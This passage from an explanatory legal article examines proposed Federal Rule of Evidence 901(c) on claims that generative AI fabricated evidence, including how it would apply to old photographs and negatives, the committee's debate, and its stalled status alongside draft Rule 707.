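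The dissent relied on factors that the same court had adopted for sound recordings in 1974, including whether the operator was competent, whether anyone had changed or deleted anything, and how the recording had been preserved. Few people who find a tape from 1964 could satisfy all of them, because the operator is probably dead. The questions about gaps and custody are still useful, and they apply to film too. A missing strip of negatives in the middle of a roll needs an explanation, especially if the person who supplied the film has an interest in the case.

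*Amyda*, the Tesla case and *Belt* all concern digital recordings, and none settles how a court would treat a claim that AI made a photograph said to be from 1964. The need for specific evidence and the use of circumstantial details to authenticate a picture both carry over to older photographs. The usual evidence differs because a negative has no metadata but may have neighbouring frames, dated prints and a register entry. An owner with these is in a stronger position than the prosecutors in *Amyda*, who had neither the device nor the file's history, but an owner with only a scan and no living witness is in a weaker position.

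### The text of draft Rule 901(c)

A committee of judges and lawyers that proposes changes to the federal evidence rules has been working on deepfakes since 2023. Its chair, the New York federal judge Jesse Furman, published the latest draft of a new Rule 901(c) in May. The draft that Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out would work in two steps:

1. A party who says that generative AI fabricated all or part of an item must "present evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication". Otherwise the court will not look into it.
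2. If the opponent does this, the judge may admit the item only when the party offering it "demonstrates to the court that it is more likely than not authentic".

The opponent must normally give notice before the trial. At the May meeting, the members agreed on simpler wording for this requirement, which calls for "reasonable pretrial notice" to all other parties but doesn't require it to be in writing. The report still prints the earlier wording. Its summary also mistakenly says at one point that the opponent must prove authenticity in the second step, but the draft clearly puts that burden on the proponent.

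The first step is close to what the Iowa court did in *Amyda*. The second step is the main change. A judge who thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a photograph is genuine may well have to admit it today, but under the draft would have to exclude it once the opponent had met the first step. Testimony from a witness who recognises the people in the picture would usually no longer be enough because, as the official note points out, the witness may sincerely believe that a deepfake is real. Satisfying one of the other examples in Rule 901(b), including the one for ancient documents, would usually not be enough either.

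### Whether the draft reaches paper and film

The draft covers any "item of evidence", and it defines generative AI as a system that produces synthetic images, video, audio, text "and other digital content". When a government lawyer asked at the May meeting whether the draft was limited to audio and video, Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts rules for the committee, said it was not. The draft therefore covers a scan of a letter or negative if the opponent says that AI fabricated the scan. It probably also covers an AI image printed on photographic paper from 1964, because AI fabricated the image even though a person made the print.

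It also applies to exhibits that need no witness under Rule 902, and the note identifies newspapers as the most obvious risk. This could affect people defending an old photograph, because they often rely on a newspaper page. They should be ready to produce the bound volume from a library, since a downloaded image of the page is much easier to fake.

The draft would not cover a darkroom composite or a letter forged by hand, however good the forgery. The standard of proof would therefore depend on how the opponent says the forgery was made. If the company claims, with some evidence, that someone used AI to add drums to the photograph, the town must prove to the judge that the photograph is authentic. If the company has equally good evidence that the photographer added them in his darkroom in 1964, the old low threshold applies. An opponent who has only a suspicious scan may not know which method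 a forger used, and would have a strong incentive to say it was AI.

AI-restored pictures are also likely to cause trouble. Suppose the town's lawyers offer a sharpened version of the photograph with an AI company's watermark. The watermark is evidence that AI fabricated at least part of the picture, so the opposing company might well meet the first step. The town could then withdraw that version and offer a plain scan with the negative. A family that threw away the print after restoring it could not do this.

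The company would struggle to meet even the first step for a negative that has been in an archive since 1987, because no reasonable person could conclude that an AI image generator made it unless someone had tampered with the collection. The draft would therefore matter most for scans that surface late and have no documented source. Many of those will be fakes, but some will be genuine family records.

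### Arguments for and against the draft

Supporters say that AI fakes are easier to make and harder to detect than older forgeries, and that video and sound affect jurors especially strongly. According to the minutes attached to Furman's report, Capra gave the example of a video whose authenticity is credibly challenged. Under the present rules, the proponent can answer the challenge with a witness who says he recognises the people shown, and the video goes to the jury. Capra said that a federal court in Virginia had accepted witness testimony in this way.

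Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department, who thought the draft wasn't ready, asked how an opponent could meet the first step if AI fakes are undetectable. Capra suggested that there would be other signs, such as the device the item came from or its position among genuine items. This is a good answer for old records, where a wrong position in a box or on a roll can be stronger evidence than anything in the picture. Furman worried instead that the first step might be too easy, because a defendant could swear that he is not the man in the video. A retired manager of the chemical company could likewise swear that nobody buried drums behind the plant.

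AI-image detectors could also make the first step too easy for an opponent, who could run a real scan through several of them and bring to court only the score that most suggests a fake. A judge would have to ask how often that detector flags genuine scans of film as fake.

Shapiro also warned that a new rule might encourage parties to raise deepfake claims, which would delay trials and force the government to hire experts. Other members said that forgeries have always been hard to detect, that judges have experience with them, and that presenting fake evidence is already a crime. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, made a similar argument in 2020 and still thinks that courts have the tools they need, according to Starling Lab (2026).

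Capra replied that jurors can't spot deepfakes, whereas judges see many cases and will gain experience. His claim about judges is doubtful, since legal training made no difference in the Florida State University study. Judges have other advantages, since they can hear experts before the trial and insist on seeing the negative, but those powers don't depend on the draft.

There is also little evidence yet of how often the problem arises. The courts' research agency surveyed all federal trial judges, and 931 (45 per cent) replied. Only 15 had encountered a deepfake challenge. Of the judges who had not, 82 per cent said they would ask for some initial showing before considering one, and a narrow majority thought the rules should change. The survey can't show how many fakes passed unnoticed. One judge described a defendant who had fabricated audiovisual evidence that led to someone else's indictment.

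The first step would help people defending genuine old records because it would stop an opponent from demanding proof with a bare claim. The second step is harder to justify as drafted. If judges should decide whether a seriously disputed picture is probably authentic, they should do so whether the suspected tool is an image generator or scissors. James Dever, who chairs the committee above Furman's, asked why the draft should treat AI differently from other forgery, and Furman wondered whether it should cover all fakes. Capra was reluctant because a broader rule would change settled law in many areas, including the authentication of social media posts. But the narrower version would make lawyers argue about what counts as generative AI before they could argue about the picture.

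### Where the draft stands

Neither Rule 901(c) nor any similar rule is in force in the federal courts. In May 2026 the committee decided that a change wasn't justified for now because courts had reported so few cases. It didn't vote on releasing the draft for public comment, but planned to keep the draft ready in case the problem grew. It also arranged to hear from AI experts and trial lawyers at its autumn meeting, including on whether the rule was needed.

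Lexvisio's *federal rules committee still reviewing ai expert witnesses* (2026) gave the date of that meeting as 15 October. A day later, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported warnings from OpenAI and Meta that deepfakes could make it harder for courts to tell what is genuine. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, however, says officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project. It cites concerns about the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. Furman had said in May that even a draft published that summer couldn't take effect before December 2028. The committee didn't publish one, so December 2029 is now the earliest realistic date.

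The same project includes draft Rule 707, which people sometimes confuse with Rule 901(c). Rule 707 would cover evidence that everyone agrees came from AI, such as a program's conclusion that the man beside the drums is the company's former manager. A party who offered that conclusion without an expert would have to show that the program's methods were reliable, just as it would for an expert's methods. The rule would not address whether the photograph was genuine, but it could apply to a detector's finding that the photograph is fake, if a party presented that finding to the jury without an expert. The committee revised Rule 707 in May after mixed public comments and put the revised draft on hold as well.
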